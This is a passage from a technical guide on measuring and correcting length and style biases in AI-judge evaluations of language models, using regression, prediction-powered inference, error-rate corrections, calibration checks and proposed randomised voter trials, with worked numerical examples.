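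One check is to pad the baseline's answers to the length of the model's and rerun the judge. With an edit effect of 0.8, the model's win rate should fall from 73.1% to about 55%. If it falls only to 65%, the estimate doesn't transfer to these comparisons. Passing the check doesn't prove that natural wordiness affects the judge as padding does, since both measurements use artificial text.

### Adding a measure of quality to the regression

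Another way to stop length from getting credit for quality is to include quality in the regression. *Play Favorites* does this to test whether judges favour their own answers. Leaving out some terms, its equation is

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + error

The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows the human score, and γ is the bonus it gives its own writing. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the other. If we compared only the judge's scores, a judge that writes better answers would look like one that favours itself.

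Three trained annotators scored nine models' answers to 596 prompts on six aspects of quality, such as completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified. Length didn't explain this, since adding a length term for each judge barely changed the estimates.

In a regression that includes human scores, the length coefficient measures the part of the judge's length preference that people don't share. Using the equation without a length term means assuming there is no such part. *Play Favorites* warns that if a judge strongly prefers long answers and people don't, but the judge's own answers are short, its length bias can offset its self-favouritism and hide it.

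The human scores are also noisy. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but most scores were high, so their agreement after correcting for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.28. Controlling for these scores may therefore leave some of the effect of quality, which would appear as an effect of length.

Software can measure some aspects of content without human raters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses human and AI preferences with a regression that includes both length and the share of each answer's content missing from the other answer. It estimates that share with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. The estimate can distinguish an answer that repeats itself from one that adds information, but it doesn't measure whether the information is true.

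### Correcting a judge with a human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, corrects a judge's average result without a list of style features. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 2,000 prompts and A wins 64%. People then compare the same responses on a random 200 of those prompts.

| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B |
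|---|---|---|
| People chose A | 97 | 11 |
| People chose B | 29 | 63 |

People chose A in 108 of these pairs (54%), and the judge chose A in 126 (63%). The judge was therefore too generous to A by nine points, and PPI applies that correction to the full set:

64% + (54% − 63%) = 55%

The nine points include any consistent error that favours A, such as the judge's excess preference for length, headers or tone, and nobody has to work out which errors caused them.

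The judge's 64% is based on 2,000 verdicts and has a margin of error of two points. The corrected 55% has a margin of about six, because the correction is based on only 200 human verdicts. An analyst who subtracts the nine points but keeps the two-point margin will greatly overstate the precision of the result. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 54% with a margin of about seven, so in this example the judge adds only a little precision.

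A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and decides how much weight to give the judge:

human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The analyst estimates λ from the data, so a judge whose verdicts correlate weakly with human verdicts gets little weight. Here the best value is about 0.62, which gives 54.6%.

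Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In this formula, n is the number of labelled pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.36, so combining the 200 labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 300 labels would alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels for each model. If ρ² is below about 0.2, he advises discarding the judge's scores or improving the judge.

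The labelled pairs must be a random sample. If people label only the interesting or difficult pairs, the judge's average error on those pairs may differ from its error elsewhere. Developers also mustn't use those labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on the labelled pairs than it is on the rest.

### A length bias that hid an improvement

Arawjo packaged these corrections in software called evalstats and demonstrated it on simulated data. In the simulated scenario, a student changes the prompt of an interview-practice tool to make its written feedback plainer and shorter. A judge scores the old and new versions out of 25 on 60 practice sessions. The new version is truly better by 1.5 points, but the judge adds 1.3 points for each standard deviation of length.

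On the raw scores, the new version was 0.08 points behind, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. With human scores for 15 sessions under each version, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Across 60 random draws of the simulation, the raw estimate averaged 0.24 and the corrected one 1.46. With this few labels, the correction changed the student's conclusion in only about 63% of the draws.

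The judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, so checking agreement alone would have reassured the student. But for several common measures of agreement on rating scales, Arawjo's simulations produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random error and a small, steady bias gives a precise but wrong estimate of the difference.

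Arawjo also found a false result in real data, though he didn't trace it to style. The averaged scores of six judges on 860 essays by English learners suggested that writing quality differed between four topics (p = 0.0002). The judges' agreement with people seemed respectable (kappa = 0.66), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did PPI with 30 human-scored essays per topic (p = 0.31). When he redrew the human-scored sample 300 times, PPI showed a significant difference in 5% of the draws, about the rate expected by chance.

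### Reusing a correction for other models

A correction estimated for one model can be wrong for another that writes differently, so PPI needs human labels for each model. At 30 labels per model, AlpacaEval's 128 models would have required 3,840 labels. Two related methods are designed to reuse labels across models, but they make different assumptions about what stays the same from one model to another.

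Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for the judge's error rates. For a win rate, these come from two quantities: q₁, the chance that the judge chooses A when people do, and q₀, the chance that it chooses B when people do. If p is the judge's raw win rate for A, then

corrected win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, q₁ is 97/108, or 0.90, and q₀ is 63/92, or 0.68. The raw 64% becomes 56%, close to the PPI estimate.

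The two methods differ more when the labels come from an older comparison. Suppose people prefer a new model only 30% of the time, and the judge's error rates haven't changed. The judge's reported win rate will be 49%, because there are now more losses that can be misclassified as wins. Subtracting the old nine points gives 40%, while Lee and colleagues' formula gives the correct 30%.

A change of style can also make this formula fail. Suppose the new model's true win rate against its opponent is 50%, but it pads its answers and the judge now recognises only half of its losses. The raw win rate is 70%, and the formula with the old error rates lowers it only to 66%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can influence a judge's errors, and discuss letting the error rates depend on them.

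They tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the pairs to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the bias in all six models' win rates, but the 95% intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard. For all seven judges whose error rates they estimated on Arena, the same human labels alone would have given more precise estimates. But on AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve precision.

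In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test whether a correction still works for each new model. They first fit a curve that predicts a trusted label from the judge's score and the answer's length. If the judge overrates long answers, the curve predicts a lower label for a long answer than for a short one with the same score. They then collect a small labelled sample from the new model and average the trusted label minus the prediction. An average far from zero means the curve doesn't suit the new model, even if that model answered the same prompts used to fit the curve. An average near zero can still hide errors that cancel, so they suggest also checking the average within each of ten bands.

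On 4,961 Arena prompts answered by five model configurations, trusted labels for 5% of the data were enough to put pairs of configurations in the right order 99% of the time. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful configuration that the curve had overrated. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment measures how well a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's scores. If GPT-5 favours long answers, the corrected scores will have the same bias.

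For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues predict the verdict as if both answers were the same length. Landesberg and Narayan instead leave each answer at its actual length and predict what the trusted rater would think of it, so the corrected score still rewards a full explanation if that rater values one.

### Style preferences in the human labels

Correcting a judge towards human votes removes only the part of its style preference that voters don't share. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena's data, warns that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully. It says many of these effects are hard to eliminate while collecting votes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Giving accuracy its own score improved the AI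 judges' evaluations but made no significant difference for crowd workers.

This doesn't matter for predicting votes, but measuring content requires labels from another source, such as experts or known answers.

Evaluators could also combine PPI with matched construction by removing style differences from the labelled sample. They would rewrite both answers in each of the 200 pairs as plain prose of similar length, have people vote on the rewritten pairs, and use those votes to correct the judge's verdicts on the original 2,000. PPI allows this because the judge and the voters don't have to see the same version. The result estimates what people would choose with style held equal, and only a tenth of the pairs need rewriting. But any fact lost in rewriting affects the result, and the judge's verdicts will probably correlate less with these votes than with votes on the original pairs, so the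 same number of labels will give a less precise estimate.

### Randomised trials with voters

Nobody appears to have published results from the randomised trials of style that LMSYS hoped to run. Arena's copy of the 2024 post on style control still lists them as future work, though old posts are often not updated.

Arena randomises which models face each other, but this doesn't separate style from content because each model has its own style. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025, preliminary draft) analyses these comparisons and finds that voters' tastes differ mainly over features such as readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. An average style effect could therefore hide large differences between groups of voters.

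Formatting would be the easiest feature to test. The site could pick one answer in each battle at random, then randomly show or strip its markdown. Because the format is random, a difference in win rate between the two versions would be an effect of formatting. Detecting a change from 50% to 52.5% would take about 6,300 votes for each version, and detecting a change to 50.5% would take 25 times as many. Length would be harder to test, since the site would have to rewrite answers while users wait, and the delay can itself affect votes.

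A trial could also test findings that existing votes cannot settle. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text had a much weaker association with winning in longer conversations. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the weaker association might reflect which users continue rather than how they react to bold text.

The results would show how much the edit affects people's choices, for comparison with its effect on the judge's. Suppose markdown adds 0.05 to an answer's log-odds of winning with voters and 0.30 with an AI judge. To predict votes, an evaluator should subtract the excess of 0.25 from the judge's log-odds. To predict the judge's choice between equally formatted answers, the evaluator should subtract all 0.30.

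### Choosing a method

An adjusted ranking also depends on which features the analyst controls for. In the French votes, adjusting for formatting alone lowered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 19 places. Adding length, vocabulary and sentence structure lowered it by 48, and moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. This is another reason to publish the raw ranking as well.

| Purpose | Method | Check to run | What to report |
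|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking deployed models | Regression adjustment; for an AI judge, also PPI with a random human-labelled sample for each model | Count the comparisons near equal length, and pad some answers to see whether the slope reflects the judge's bias | Raw and adjusted rankings side by side, the features controlled, their coefficients, and intervals that include the error in the correction |
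| Testing a judge | Matched pairs with verified labels, in which the better answer has the richer style as often as the plainer one | Try to predict the labels from surface features alone | Accuracy when style favours the better answer, favours the worse one or is equal, and the share of planted errors the judge detects |
| Measuring a style bias | Rewritten pairs, preferably with two rewrites of each answer | Have people confirm that the edits are neutral, and measure how much the style changed | Effect per unit of style with its interval, the judge's prompt, and people's reaction to the same edits |
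| Training a reward model | Training pairs in which style doesn't predict the preferred answer, or a correction to the scores | Compare accuracy on pairs where style helps and where it misleads, and watch the length of answers from models trained with the scores | Accuracy before and after correction, and the trained model's raw and adjusted win rates |
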